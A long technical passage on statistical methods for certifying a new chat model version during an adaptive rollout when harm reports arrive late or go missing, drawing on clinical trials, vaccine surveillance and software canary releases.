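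Here $m$ is the number of old-version users in the block whose outcomes have just arrived, and $m'$ is the number in the pending block. The factor $q$ uses the older table $x_{t-1}$ because it was the latest one available when the rule split the pending block. With blocks of 30, a pending block has 31 possible splits, compared with about a billion ordered lists of version assignments.

The saving shrinks if the developer updates more often than reports mature. With a seven-day delay and daily blocks of 30 users, seven blocks are pending at once, and their splits can combine in up to 28 billion ways. A weekly block of 210 users has only 211 possible splits. The developer could also restrict the rule to a short list of daily splits, such as 1%, 5%, 20%, 50% and 100%, and assign exactly the chosen share of users. Seven pending blocks then have at most 78,125 combinations. I expect weekly updates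 to lose fairly little, since daily updates would also use week-old outcomes.

### A surgery trial that ran several sequences at once

In the 1993 surgery trial of two anti-clotting treatments reported by Reiertsen and colleagues, the investigators handled delay differently. Their play-the-winner rule chose each patient's treatment using the previous patient's outcome. A success meant no adverse event in the week after surgery, so new patients often arrived before the last outcome was known. The investigators therefore divided patients into sequences and applied the rule within each one separately. They started a new sequence whenever a patient arrived while every existing sequence was waiting for an outcome.

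This makes the exact analysis much easier. The sequences don't influence each other, so Baas and colleagues could lay them end to end and restart the rule at each join. The rule capped run length at 15, so recording the current treatment and run length multiplies the number of states by at most 30, however many patients are waiting. The trial report didn't give the sequence lengths, so Baas and colleagues assumed 24 sequences of 5 to 19 patients, based on a figure in the report.

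The investigators had estimated adverse event rates of 17.0% with enoxaparin and 25.2% with dextran-70, and reported a p-value of 0.05. Their test came from survival analysis and compared how long the runs on each treatment lasted. Baas and colleagues took it to be the log-rank test, which relies on a large-sample approximation, and simulated 100,000 trials at each of many adverse event rates shared by both treatments. The test's error rate was always close to 5%, but at 28.4% of those rates it exceeded 5% by more than simulation noise could easily explain. At the investigators' estimated rates, its power was 40.5%, about three percentage points below that of the total-harms test. The exact tests guaranteed an error rate of at most 5% and had slightly more power, but they would also have missed a difference of this size more than half the time.

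At those rates, the design would on average give the better treatment to 58% of patients. Without delay or the 15-patient limit, play-the-winner would approach 60% in a long trial, so running separate sequences reduced that share only slightly. This is probably because play-the-winner uses only the latest outcome and the current run. Thompson sampling pools all earlier outcomes, so splitting a rollout into 24 separate experiments would probably reduce its share much more.

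The trial also had two successes that the investigators misclassified as failures. Baas and colleagues left misclassification out of their main analysis because it was so rare, but they show how to include it by giving the rule a known probability of switching treatment after a success. Overturned harm reports would have the same effect in a rollout, because a false report would already have moved traffic by the time a reviewer corrected the final table.

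### What delay does to harm and power

If all outcomes are known by the final analysis, delay tends to make an adaptive experiment behave more like one with a fixed split. Williamson, Jacko and Jaki (2021), in *Generalisations of a Bayesian Decision-Theoretic Randomisation Procedure*, simulated this in 75-patient trials, using a form of randomized dynamic programming that also penalises ending with too few patients on either treatment. When one treatment succeeded 50% of the time and the other 10%, about 83% of patients received the better treatment without delay, 73% with a delay of 25 patients and 60% with a delay of 50. Power rose with the delay but with diminishing returns, as the first five patients of delay added about as much power as the next ten.

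This is because a rule cannot adapt until it has outcomes. With a fixed delay of 25, the first 25 patients in these simulations were split evenly. The longer delay also reduced bias. When the true success rates were 50% and 30%, the estimated difference was on average 1.3 percentage points too large with a delay of five and 0.5 points too large with a delay of 25.

A rollout gets this benefit only if it starts by splitting traffic evenly between the versions. If the new version starts at 1% of traffic and 3,000 users are pending before the first report, about 30 of them got the new version. At a harm rate of 1%, there is a 74% chance that none of those 30 will report harm.

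Williamson and colleagues also tried random delays, in which each pending patient had the same chance of responding at every step. Even when the average delay was 100 patients, longer than the whole trial, the rule gave the better treatment to about 67% of patients. It could still adapt because about 18% of outcomes arrive within 20 assignments, whereas with a fixed delay that long, none would have arrived during the trial. This partly contradicts the common opinion that adaptive allocation is pointless when delays are long.

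Mukherjee (2026), in *Efficient response-adaptive randomization for multi-arm trials with prioritized composite endpoints*, found a milder version of the same effect in simulated three-treatment cancer trials with 300 patients. As the average delay in assessing tumours rose from almost nothing to four months, the share of patients on the best treatment fell from 41.6% to 39.0%. Enrolling 60 patients a month instead of 10 lowered that share from 43.3% to 40.6%, because more patients entered before earlier results were available.

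These simulations are better evidence about harm and power than about false certification. Williamson and colleagues report that the type I error rate stayed at or below its 10% target for every fixed delay, but their main results cover only the case in which both treatments succeed half the time. Mukherjee's simulated error rates, 5.2% to 5.7% against a 5% target, come from trials without delay. None of these simulations covers conditions close to those of a chat model with a harm rate of one in a thousand.

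### Why the large-sample results don't settle the matter

Delay often makes no difference in the limit of large samples. In *Asymptotic Properties of Adaptive Designs for Clinical Trials with Delayed Response*, Bai, Hu and Rosenberger (2002) studied a family of urn rules that includes randomized play-the-winner. They proved that maximum likelihood estimates, such as the observed harm rates, keep their usual large-sample properties even when the delay depends on both the treatment and the patient's response.

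Zhang (2014), in *Response-adaptive randomization*, gives a condition under which this kind of result holds for many other rules. The probability that an outcome is still pending after $\ell$ more patients have arrived must satisfy

$$P(\text{still pending after } \ell \text{ arrivals}) \le C\,\ell^{-\beta}, \qquad \beta \ge 2$$

for some constant $C$. The number of pending outcomes then grows more slowly than $\sqrt{n}$, which is the scale of the chance variation in the data, so pending outcomes eventually stop mattering. The condition holds, for example, if patients arrive at random at a constant average rate and delays follow an exponential distribution.

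Pending harms can take a very long time to become small relative to chance variation. Suppose 1,000 users arrive each day, reports take three days on average and the harm rate is 1%. About 30 harms are then pending at any moment. After 10,000 users, the total number of harms has a standard deviation of about 10, a third of the number pending. The standard deviation grows as more users arrive, but it reaches ten times the number pending only after about nine million users, or 25 years at this rate.

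Serving more users per day doesn't reduce the share of outcomes still pending, because the number pending grows in proportion to the total. In a seven-day rollout with steady traffic and a three-day delay, three-sevenths of the outcomes are pending when the last user arrives. The limit in the theorem describes a rollout that keeps running longer, but developers usually get large samples from heavy traffic.

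Zhang and Zhang (2026), in *Group Efficient Randomized-Adaptive Designs with Delayed and Missing Responses*, extend the theory to patients who enrol in groups, which is closer to a rollout with blocks. They prove that the split settles at its target and that its variation around the target is as small as possible in the limit. Besides a condition on delays, they require each group to become small compared with the square root of the number of patients so far. In a rollout with five stages of 10,000 users, each stage is far larger than the square root of the final total of 50,000, which is about 224.

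Mukherjee allows any delays with a finite average, as long as they are independent of outcomes. User reports violate the independence condition because harmed users eventually report and unharmed users never do. Bai and colleagues' result allows delays to depend on outcomes.

Even where the conditions hold, these theorems describe the split and the estimates only in the limit. They don't bound the type I error rate at any particular sample size, and that rate can be far too high even without delay. For their main simulations, with 200 patients, Zhang and Zhang report how close the split came to its target and how many treatments failed, but not the type I error rate.

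### Random delays, and versions whose harms surface later

Reports rarely arrive exactly $d$ users late. Even if every report took exactly three days, the number of users who arrive in three days would vary. Baas and colleagues leave random enrolment to future work, but some cases need only a small extension of their method.

Suppose an automated grader scores every conversation, and its processing time has nothing to do with the version or the result. The developer can then treat the recorded times as fixed and run the recursion with the users who were actually pending at each assignment. The error rate is at most $\alpha$ for every pattern of times, so it is at most $\alpha$ overall. However, the developer can't calculate the critical values until the rollout is over, and there may still be too many pending users to compute the recursion.

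User reports are harder, because silence could mean that a user is unharmed or that a report is still on its way. If the rule reacts to each report as it arrives, it learns about harms sooner than it learns about their absence. The path coefficient then also depends on how long reports take. Write $F_O$ and $F_N$ for the distributions of reporting times for harms on the old and new versions. If the harm rates are equal,

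$$P(x \mid h) = \frac{g(x;\,F_O, F_N)}{\binom{n}{h}}$$

The harm rate still cancels, but the p-value now depends on the reporting times. In the four-user rollout, the p-value for old 1/2, new 0/2 is 0.4375 if the old version's reports are instant and 0.375 if they are one assignment late. If an unknown fraction of them are late, the true p-value is between the two, and the developer can safely use only the larger value, 0.4375. A real rollout would need the same worst-case calculation over every plausible pair of reporting-time distributions for the two versions, a much larger search than Barnard's over a single harm rate.

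The distributions of reporting delays may well differ between the two versions, because a new version might make subtler mistakes that users take longer to notice. Suppose each version serves 1,000 users a day and harms 1% of them, but reports about the old version arrive the same day and reports about the new one take three days. After five days, the old version has 50 reports and the new one has 20. A rule that compares these counts will move traffic to the new version, although the two are equally harmful. The final table will be complete, but a test that assumes equal delays will use the wrong coefficients for it.

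The simplest remedy is to give every outcome the same delay. The developer sets a reporting window long enough for both versions, and the rule counts an exposure, harmful or not, only after its window has closed. The developer can also make the delay a fixed number of blocks by fixing the block sizes in advance and holding the next assignments until the required windows have closed, serving any extra users outside the experiment.

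Under this rule, a harm reported in the first hour has no effect on traffic until the window closes, perhaps a week later. Few developers would accept that for severe harms without an emergency rollback that acts on fresh reports. The rollback is then part of the allocation rule, so the calculation must again account for how quickly severe reports arrive.

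## Harm reports still missing when the data are analysed

So far, the developer has always waited for the last harm reports before running the test. A developer who analyses the data sooner has to decide how to count recent users who have reported nothing. Lindon and Kallus (2026), in *Design-Based Anytime-Valid Inference for Randomized Experiments with Delayed Outcomes and Staggered Entry*, note that practitioners routinely enter a zero for any event they haven't yet observed. In a rollout, that means counting every silent user as unharmed, even though some will report a harm later, so both versions look safer than they are. The error is usually larger for the new version, because its traffic is growing and more of its users are recent.

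### Two equally harmful versions

Suppose both versions harm 10 in 10,000 users. Half of the harm reports arrive in the week of exposure and half in the week after. The rollout serves 100,000 users a week, and the new version gets 10% of them in week 1 and 50% in week 2. These are the expected counts at the end of week 2:

| | New version | Old version |
|---|---|---|
| Week 1 exposures | 10,000 | 90,000 |
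| Reports from week 1 exposures | 10 | 90 |
| Week 2 exposures | 50,000 | 50,000 |
| Reports so far from week 2 exposures | 25 | 25 |
| Total reports / total exposures | 35 / 60,000 | 115 / 140,000 |
| Reports per 10,000 exposures | 5.8 | 8.2 |

The standard large-sample comparison of two proportions gives a $z$ statistic of about 1.78 and a one-sided p-value of about 0.04, although the versions are equally harmful. With ten times the traffic, $z$ would be about 5.6 and the p-value about one in a hundred million, because more traffic reduces only the random error.

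An exact test doesn't correct for the missing reports. Fisher's test would be exact for complete data if the developer had fixed the 10% and 50% shares in advance. On these incomplete counts, it also gives a p-value of about 0.04, and a developer using it at the 5% level would falsely certify the new version in about half of such rollouts. The test fails because the outcomes are no longer exchangeable. At the end of week 2, a user from week 1 is twice as likely to have a report on record as a user from week 2, and nine in ten week 1 users had the old version. A report on record therefore has a 23% chance of being about the new version, but Fisher's test assumes 30%, the new version's share of all exposures. The right path coefficients can't fix this either, because they account for how the rule assigned users and don't correct errors in the outcome data.

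The error also feeds back into the traffic. At the end of week 1, both versions had 5 reports per 10,000 exposures, so the false difference comes entirely from the new version's growth in week 2. Given the week 2 counts, Thompson sampling would put the probability that the new version is safer at about 96% and send it that share of the next users. Suppose the developer caps the share at 90%:

| End of week | New version's share that week | Reports per 10,000, new | Reports per 10,000, old | One-sided p-value |
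|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10% | 5.0 | 5.0 | 0.50 |
| 2 | 50% | 5.8 | 8.2 | 0.04 |
| 3 | 90% | 7.0 | 9.7 | 0.006 |
| 4 | 90% | 8.1 | 9.7 | 0.05 |

In week 3, the new version gets more traffic because its observed harm rate is lower. The extra traffic lowers that rate further, because many of the added users' harm reports have not arrived yet. Meanwhile, most of the old version's remaining users are ones whose reports have all arrived, so its observed rate rises towards the true one. The gap between the two observed rates starts to close only when the new version's share of traffic stops growing.

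Advertisers have measured a similar effect in a live system. *A Feedback Shift Correction in Predicting Conversion Rates under Delayed Feedback* (2020) compared two models that predict how likely an ad is to lead to a purchase or other *conversion*. These predictions are used to set bids for ad space. One model ignored delayed conversions, and the other corrected for them. In a 14-day test on about a million ad impressions, the corrected model led to higher bids and significantly more conversions, at about the same cost per conversion. The paper attributes this to the uncorrected model's predictions being too low. The same mistake is worse in a rollout, because underestimating a version's harm rate sends it more traffic.

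### Counting only matured exposures

The reporting window that gives the allocation rule equal delays can protect the test in the same way. *Sequential Probability Ratio Test using Z-Statistics (SPRT-z)* (Ho and Thomas, 2026) describes this practice at the software company Atlassian. Each user enters the test at the end of a fixed window, such as seven days, and the analysis excludes anything that happens to that user afterwards.

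In the two-week example, a window covering the week of exposure and the week after removes the false difference, leaving 10 reports in 10,000 exposures on the new version and 90 in 90,000 on the old one. The same window must apply to both reports and exposures. If the developer dropped the week 2 exposures but kept their early reports, the new version would appear to have 35 reports in 10,000 exposures. The developer must also leave out reports that arrive after the window closes, because there has been more time for them to arrive from older exposures, most of which are on the old version.

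Counting only harms reported within a set window makes the test exact again, because every exposure whose window has closed has a final outcome. If the developer fixes the cutoff in advance, the test can treat the first 100,000 users as the whole experiment, because later assignments can't change earlier ones. The path coefficients still have to reflect the data available to the allocation rule at each update, as in the calculations for fixed delays.

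Using a "final value" assumes that nobody will revise the records later. Yih (2013), in *Developing Methods for Timely and Frequent Data Accrual in Vaccine Safety Surveillance*, compared two versions of the data on seizures after flu vaccination. At one data provider, 3 of 60 cases had disappeared by the second version. Yih's solution was to freeze the data and results of each completed analysis. A developer whose reviewers sometimes overturn harm reports could make the window long enough to include the review.

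Using a window delays the results. At the end of week 2, the test leaves out half of the exposures and a third of the reports, so it has only ten reports on the new version. In the US vaccine surveillance system that Yih described, the most recent mature data were typically six to nine months old. This is a serious problem for flu vaccines, because by then most people who want one have already had it. Leite (2018) reviewed 31 near-real-time vaccine surveillance systems and found that some delayed their analyses, while others adjusted for the missing data.

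The window also has to be long enough for the type of harm. *Real-Time Pharmacovigilance*, a review of rapid vaccine monitoring, explains that the method suits acute reactions such as anaphylaxis, which occur within a fairly well-defined period after vaccination. It suits outcomes such as cancer less well, because they can take months or years to appear. Likewise, a two-week window might catch most harms from a wrong drug dose but few from a user's slowly growing dependence on a chatbot. A certificate based on the window doesn't cover harms reported after it, so it should include the window's length.

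### Comparing exposures of the same age

A developer who can't wait can compare users who arrived in the same week, or on the same day if the split changes daily. In week 2, each version had 50,000 exposures and has 25 reports so far. Both counts are too low by the same factor, so the comparison is fair.

To combine the weeks, the developer fixes the number of reports from each one. If the versions are equally harmful, each report from week 1 has a 10% chance of being about the new version, and each report from week 2 has a 50% chance. The expected number on the new version is therefore

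$$0.1 \times 100 + 0.5 \times 50 = 35$$

which is exactly the count in the example. This comparison uses all 150 reports and needs no estimate of the delay.

Lindon and Kallus get the same correction by weighting. They weight each report by one over the probability that the user would be assigned the version they received. The weighted total for a version estimates how many reports there would have been by now if every user had received it. This gives $10/0.1 + 25/0.5 = 150$ reports for the new version and $90/0.9 + 25/0.5 = 150$ for the old one. Their confidence intervals hold at every moment of the experiment, but only approximately, for large samples. Lindon and Kallus also assume that users are assigned independently, which isn't true when the allocation rule responds to harm reports.

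If the developer fixed the weekly splits in advance, applying Fisher's calculation within each week and combining the results gives an exact test. If the developer shifted traffic in response to harm reports, the path coefficients depend on how quickly reports arrive, so the developer again needs closed windows or a worst-case calculation.

Greene, Kulldorff and colleagues (2011) used a related method for vaccine safety in *Near real‐time vaccine safety surveillance with partially accrued data*. They compared each person's adverse events in a risk window with those in a comparison window, and counted an event only if it fell in a week that had already passed for both windows, so that neither window gained extra events by starting earlier.

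Comparing users of the same age fails if the versions' harms surface at different speeds. Suppose only a quarter of the new version's reports arrive in the week of exposure, and the rest a week later. In week 2, the new version will have 12.5 reports on average, against 25 for the old one. Lindon and Kallus simulated a similar problem with purchases. Customers in the treatment group bought sooner, but they were less likely to buy and spent less. The treatment looked better early on, but the control later overtook it.

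Early data are a safer basis for rolling back a version than for certifying it. Lindon and Kallus describe a real canary test in which half of the devices ran a new software version. A memory leak can take minutes or hours to crash a device, so at any moment many crashes are still to come. Even so, they detected an increase in crashes on the new version almost immediately. If a new version has more harm reports than the old one among users of the same age, the developer has good reason to pause it. The difference might only mean that the new version's harms show up sooner, in which case the pause is unnecessary. But a developer who certifies a version because it has fewer early reports risks exposing everyone to harms that haven't shown up yet.

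### Estimating the share of reports still to come

The developer can also correct the counts, using an estimate of how many reports are still on their way. Let $F(a)$ be the share of eventual reports that arrive within $a$ weeks of exposure, and let $n_s$ be the number of exposures in week $s$. The corrected harm rate at time $t$ is

$$\hat\theta_t = \frac{\text{reports so far}}{\sum_s n_s\,F(t-s)}$$

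The correction weights each exposure by the share of its reports that should have arrived by now. In the two-week example, the new version's denominator is $10{,}000 + 0.5 \times 50{,}000 = 35{,}000$ and the old version's is 115,000. Both corrected rates are then 10 per 10,000.

Vaccine researchers apply the same correction to the number of adverse events they would expect without any effect of the vaccine. In Yih's example, historical data predict 10 events in the six weeks after vaccination. After two weeks, only a third of that period has passed, which leaves 3.3. A quarter of such events lead to hospital admission, and 5% of those records have arrived. The rest are treated in emergency departments, where 60% have arrived. The expected number on record is therefore

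$$3.3 \times (0.25 \times 0.05 + 0.75 \times 0.60) \approx 1.5$$

Three observed events would look reassuring next to 10, but they are twice the corrected figure.

$F$ is difficult to know. *Stochastic Bandit Models for Delayed Conversions* (2017), an early analysis of adaptive experiments with this kind of missing report, assumed that the delay distribution was known and the same for every option. Wang, Carrion and colleagues (2022), in *Adaptive Experimentation with Delayed Binary Feedback*, argue that this is unrealistic for online experiments, because the treatment can change the delay as well as the outcome. In the example above, where the new version's reports are slow, correcting both rates with the old version's delays gives 6.4 per 10,000 for the new version and 10 for the old.

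Wang and colleagues therefore estimate a separate delay distribution for each option during the experiment. Their system, which the Chinese retailer JD.com uses to test advertisements, alternates between two steps. Restated for harms, it first gives each silent user a probability of being harmed but not having reported yet:

$$w = \frac{\theta\,(1-F(a))}{1-\theta+\theta\,(1-F(a))}$$

where $a$ is the time since exposure. With a harm rate of 10 in 10,000 and half of the reports still to come, this is about 5 in 10,000. The second step re-estimates the delay distribution, counting each silent user as a fraction $w$ of a late report, and then uses the formula above to update the harm rate. The system repeats both steps until the estimates settle.

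This works well only if there are enough data to tell slow reports from rare harms. *Stochastic bandits with arm-dependent delays* (Manegueu, Vernade and colleagues, 2020) shows that the two can be impossible to tell apart. If every user is harmed but no report ever arrives, the data are the same as if nobody is harmed. Any new version has a milder form of this problem. Five reports from 10,000 users in their first week could mean a rate of 10 per 10,000 with half of the reports still to come, or a rate of 5 per 10,000 with none to come. Only older exposures can show which is true, and a version whose traffic is growing fast has few of them.

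Manegueu and colleagues avoid estimating the delays by assuming a limit on how many can be very long and widening their error bounds to allow for missing reports. This allowance is far too large for rare harms. With 60,000 exposures, it is at least 82 per 10,000, about eight times the harm rate in the example.

Historical delays can also go out of date. *Active Surveillance for COVID-19 Vaccine Safety Using Sequential Analysis in Korea* (Jeong, Cho and colleagues, 2026) found that insurance claims reached the database faster during the pandemic than before it. The study used the faster pattern, which raises the expected number of events, to avoid false alarms. For a safety certificate, it is more cautious to assume that reports are slow, at least for the new version. If only 25% of its reports arrive in the first week, the 35 reports in the two-week example imply a rate of 15.6 per 10,000.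 A developer could certify the new version only if it still looked safer under the slowest plausible delay. But a test that plugs in an estimated $F$ is no longer exact, because it ignores the error in the estimate.

### Grading conversations at once

An automated grader can label every conversation as soon as it ends, whether or not the user complains. This removes both the reporting delay and the ambiguity of a missing report. All 200,000 exposures in the example would have an outcome by the end of week 2, so an exact test could use them all.

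However, the grader has access only to the conversation, so it may detect dangerous medical advice but not whether the user followed it. Its error rate can also differ between versions. Suppose both versions have a true harm rate of 10 per 10,000, but the grader detects 80% of the old version's harms and only 60% of the new version's, perhaps because the new version writes more persuasively. Their rates will appear to be 8 and 6 per 10,000, and in a large rollout the test would certify the new version because of that difference.

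Delay can return if human reviewers check the labels. Suppose that within a week they finish 95% of the harmless conversations but only half of the harmful ones, which need a second opinion. Among finished reviews, the harm rate will be 5.3 per 10,000 instead of 10. *Stochastic Multi-Armed Bandits with Unrestricted Delay Distributions* (2021) notes that when one outcome arrives faster than another, the observed average is biased towards the faster one. The adaptive design by Zhang and Zhang divides by the number of responses received, which works under their assumption that a response is equally likely to be missing whatever its value. That assumption fails when harmful conversations take longer to review. Here too, the developer should wait until every review from a given day is finished.

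A developer might want to use grader labels to steer traffic and matured user reports to decide the certificate. Each user then has two outcomes, a label and a report. The total-harms test can handle this by fixing the number of users with each combination of the two, but its guarantee then holds only when the version affects neither the label nor the report.

### When users report one version's harms less often

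A harmed user may never report the harm. *A Computable Phenotype Algorithm for Postvaccination Myocarditis/Pericarditis Detection Using Real-World Data* notes that the main US system for reporting vaccine reactions relies on voluntary reports, which can lead to underreporting. If the same share of harmed users report under both versions, the comparison loses power but stays fair, whereas most of the remedies fail if the shares differ.

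The table gives the expected rates per 10,000 at the end of week 2 in the running example, with the new version first. The true harm rate is always 10 for both versions. In the middle column, only a quarter of the new version's reports arrive in the week of exposure. In the last column, the delays are equal, but the new version's harmed users are 20% less likely to report.

| Method | Same reporting | New version's reports slower | New version's harms reported less |
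|---|---|---|---|
| Raw counts | 5.8 vs 8.2 | 3.8 vs 8.2 | 4.7 vs 8.2 |
| Matured exposures, two-week window | 10 vs 10 | 10 vs 10 | 8 vs 10 |
| Same-week comparison, weighted | 7.5 vs 7.5 | 6.3 vs 7.5 | 6 vs 7.5 |
| Correction with the old version's delays | 10 vs 10 | 6.4 vs 10 | 8 vs 10 |
| Immediate grading without errors | 10 vs 10 | 10 vs 10 | 10 vs 10 |

A long enough window captures late reports but not harms that nobody reports. Reporting rates can also differ between the two versions for reasons unrelated to safety. The new version might have a redesigned interface that makes the report button harder to find, or its mistakes might be harder for users to notice. News coverage can also increase reporting. Jeong and colleagues suspect that international reports of heart inflammation after COVID-19 vaccination made Korean doctors more likely to diagnose it, which may have inflated the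 signal in their data. The developer can remove some of these causes by giving both versions the same interface and not telling users which one they have.

To check for the rest, the developer can use a *negative control*, an outcome that the treatment shouldn't affect. *Adjusting for both sequential testing and systematic error in safety surveillance* used 93 of them to look for systematic error in data on a swine flu vaccine. In a rollout, billing complaints could serve as one. If users of the new version file 20% fewer billing complaints, they are probably less inclined to report problems in general, so a 20% drop in harm reports is weak evidence of safety. Equal numbers of billing complaints are less informative, because users could still fail to notice the new version's harms.

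Auditing a random sample of conversations from each version is more direct because it shows what share of the harms had led to a report. But at 10 harms per 10,000 conversations, auditors would need to read about 100,000 conversations from each version to find 100 harms. If half of the old version's harms led to a report, a sample of 100 harms would estimate that share only to within about ten percentage points either way.

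## Repeated checks, rollout stages and early stopping

The exact tests described so far are run once, after the last user. If the developer can also certify the new version after earlier stages, each of these *interim analyses*, as clinical trialists call them, is another chance to certify it falsely by luck. In a large trial with an even split, a two-sided test at the 5% level after each of five equal stages finds a difference between identical treatments about 14% of the time. With no limit on the number of checks, repeated testing would eventually find a difference in every trial.

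The four-user rollout shows where the extra error comes from. Suppose the developer tests at the 25% level after two users and again after four. After two users, the most favourable table is old 1/1, new 0/1. Its probability, $\theta(1-\theta)$, never exceeds 25%, so the developer can certify at the first check if this table occurs. After four users, the generalized Boschloo test certifies for old 1/1, new 0/3 and for old 1/1, new 1/3. Its error rate is at most 18.8%, so each check on its own stays within the 25% limit.

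Most rollouts that would certify at the end have already done so at the first check, but a few have not. The table old 1/1, new 1/3 has a path coefficient of 1.75. Histories that passed through old 1/1, new 0/1 contribute 1.5 of this. The other 0.25 comes from histories in which both of the first two users reported harm, so the first check failed and the second succeeded. The probability of certifying at either check is therefore

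$$\theta(1-\theta) + 0.25\,\theta^2(1-\theta)^2$$

which reaches 26.6% at a common harm rate of 50%. The excess is small here because the two checks use much of the same data.

### Adding the stopping stage to the state

To do this calculation for a real rollout, Baas and colleagues also record in the state the check at which the rollout stopped. Once a table crosses the stopping threshold, it stays fixed and keeps its path coefficient to the end. The chance of certifying at any point is the total probability of all the states that stopped in the new version's favour or crossed the threshold at the last check, and this total accounts for the overlap between checks without approximation.

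Emergency rollbacks are simpler. If a rollback is final and the developer never certifies a version after rolling it back, a rollback can only prevent a certificate, so critical values that ignore rollbacks remain valid. The developer can act on severe reports as soon as they arrive without modeling how quickly they arrive, though the test loses a little power.

### The ARREST trial

ARREST compared standard life support with ECMO during resuscitation in people whose hearts had stopped outside hospital and who had a dangerous heart rhythm that resisted treatment. Success meant survival to hospital discharge.

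The investigators assigned patients in blocks of 30, up to a maximum of 150. In each block, standard treatment's share was the current probability that it was the better treatment, as in Thompson sampling, but kept between 25% and 75%. They planned to stop after any block if the probability that either treatment was better reached 0.986. They chose this threshold by simulating 10,000 trials in which 12% of patients survived on both treatments. The real trial stopped after its first block, when the probability that ECMO was better was 0.9861.

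Baas and colleagues calculated the error rate exactly, assuming that every outcome was known by the next check. At a 12% survival rate, the error rate was 4.7%, as the investigators intended. When the groups shared a higher survival rate, it rose above 5%, reaching about 8%.

To find an exact threshold, Baas and colleagues changed the state to record the highest candidate threshold crossed so far instead of the stopping stage. A single run of the recursion then covers every candidate. This turns the five checks into one unconditional test, whose statistic is the largest probability of superiority reached at any check. The exact threshold is about 0.992, and with it ARREST would have had to enrol a second block.

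### Conditioning on harms when the rollout can stop

The total-harms test is harder to combine with early stopping. It compares tables with the same number of harms among a fixed number of users, but early stopping makes the number of users depend on the outcomes. Tang and colleagues left this test out of their analysis of ARREST because combining the two is "not straightforward".

Baas and colleagues used a *Bonferroni correction*, which divides the permitted error among the tests. Five checks in two directions make ten tests, so each test is allowed a 0.5% error rate. At each check, they applied the total-harms test to the patients so far, as if the trial could not have stopped earlier. The ten error rates add up to at most 5%, however much the tests overlap.

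| Stopping threshold | Error rate at 12% survival | Highest error rate | Power, 12% vs 37% survival | Average number of patients |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tuned by simulation | 4.7% | about 8% | 90.5% | 82 |
| Unconditional exact | 2.5% | close to 5% | 85.8% | 91 |
| Conditional exact, Bonferroni | 2.4% | at most 5% | 86.6% | 100 |

The exact thresholds reduce power by four or five percentage points. The conditional test has slightly more power than the unconditional one, but it stops later because 0.5% is a strict limit for an early check. With 15 users on each version and every harm on the old one, six harms give a one-sided p-value of 0.8% and seven give 0.3%. The new version therefore can't pass the first check with fewer than seven harms, and in a rollout with rare harms, that check's share of the permitted error would go unused.

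A developer could avoid some of this waste by treating the number of harms in each block so far as fixed. If the versions are equally harmful, these numbers give no information about which version the harms came from, and the unknown rate cancels as before. At each check, the developer uses the path coefficients to choose a threshold that limits the chance of having certified by that check. The limit could be 1% after the first check, 2% after the second and 5% after the fifth. Later checks can then use any of the allowed error that an early check couldn't.

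Fewer checks also help. Tang and colleagues redesigned ARREST with longer equal-split phases and allowed no check until the phase ended. With the threshold retuned at 12% survival, the error rate still exceeded 5% at some survival rates between 2% and 22%, unless all 150 patients were split evenly and tested once. With the exact unconditional threshold, an equal-split phase of 30 patients per treatment instead of 15 restored power to about the original design's level, though fewer patients received the better treatment.

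### Reports that arrive after the rollout has stopped

When a rollout stops, some users' reporting windows are still open. In the ASCLEPIOS stroke trial, the monitoring board recommended closing recruitment when 140 patients had outcomes and another 89 had incomplete records. *Group sequential tests for delayed responses* (Hampson and Jennison, 2013) describes a case in which a trial stops because its test statistic is 2.4, above the limit of 2.3. The remaining outcomes then reduce the statistic to 2.1, and nobody has decided in advance whether that counts as a positive result.

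They solve this by setting two kinds of limit for each check before the trial starts. If the statistic crosses a stopping limit, recruitment ends permanently. The investigators then wait for the outstanding outcomes, recalculate the statistic and compare it with a separate decision limit. The type I error rate is the probability of either stopping at some check and then passing its decision limit, or completing recruitment and passing the final decision limit.

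In Hampson and Jennison's three-stage example, the decision limits after an early stop are below the usual 1.96. A trial normally reaches such a decision only after crossing a stricter stopping limit, so these limits are less lax than they look. They found that requiring at least 1.96 made little difference to the expected sample size.

Late outcomes reversed the decision in at most 1% of trials in this example, but they matter much more when the evidence for stopping is marginal. Hampson and Jennison considered trials that had only just reached the upper stopping limit in a two-stage design where the delay was 30% of the recruitment period. If the treatment had no effect, it was still declared effective at the final analysis in 46% of these trials. If it worked as well as hoped, the figure was 96%. Waiting for the late outcomes therefore removed over half of the false positives and very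 few of the true ones.

Delay also reduces the benefit of stopping early, because recruitment continues while the first outcomes are pending. With immediate outcomes, designs with two, three and five analyses reduced the average sample size by 23.5%, 29.6% and 33.7% compared with a single test. About half of this reduction was lost when the delay was a quarter of the recruitment period, as with a three-day reporting window in a twelve-day rollout.

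These designs use a normal approximation and a split that doesn't respond to outcomes. *Design and Analysis of Group Sequential Trials for Repeated Measurements*, a tutorial by Baayen, Blanche and colleagues (2025), notes that methods for delayed outcomes are still less well established than those for immediate ones. For an adaptive rollout with few harms, the developer could keep the two limits and calculate the probabilities with path coefficients. The state would contain the stopping stage and the pending block. After a stop, no new users would join, the pending block would mature, and the developer would test the final table against the decision limit.

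### How software rollouts handle repeated checks

Software teams check far more often than trialists do. Zhao and colleagues tested Uber's system with hourly checks over a week, which makes 168 tests. They used a *mixture sequential probability ratio test*, which compares how well the data fit a range of possible differences with how well they fit no difference. It raises an alert if the ratio of the first to the second ever becomes large enough. Atlassian's SPRT-z, which Ho and Thomas described, is also a type of sequential probability ratio test.

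Uber's design avoids shifting splits by comparing equal groups at every stage. In the first stage, 1% of users get the new feature, another 1% serve as the control group, and the analysis ignores the remaining 98%. Later stages use groups of up to 50% each. The results can affect how many users enter a stage, but not how the compared users are divided, so neither group can run short of data while the other grows.

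Zhao and colleagues simulated 200 rollouts for each of several schedules, using data from a real feature release. The system raised an alert in 1% to 1.5% of rollouts when the groups were identical, and in 97% to 99% when the simulation made the new feature's results 5% worse on average. Detection took 58 hours on average under a slow fixed schedule and 44 hours under a schedule that limited the estimated risk at each stage.

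In these simulations, a feature reached all users only once the test had an estimated 90% power to detect a loss of a stated size. If the true loss is at least that large, the chance of no alert is about 10% or less, so completing the rollout is roughly a non-inferiority test with a 10% error rate. The power estimate comes from a formula that Zhao and colleagues fitted to simulations and found accurate for samples above 500. The formula would need to be checked separately for a rare harm.

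Li and colleagues describe an algorithm that limits the total damage during a release. It divides the accepted risk of exceeding the damage budget among the stages. With a 5% risk and five stages, each stage can have a 1.02% chance of exceeding the budget, given that no earlier stage has done so, because $0.9898^5 \approx 0.95$. If early results are good, more of the budget remains and the next stage can be larger.

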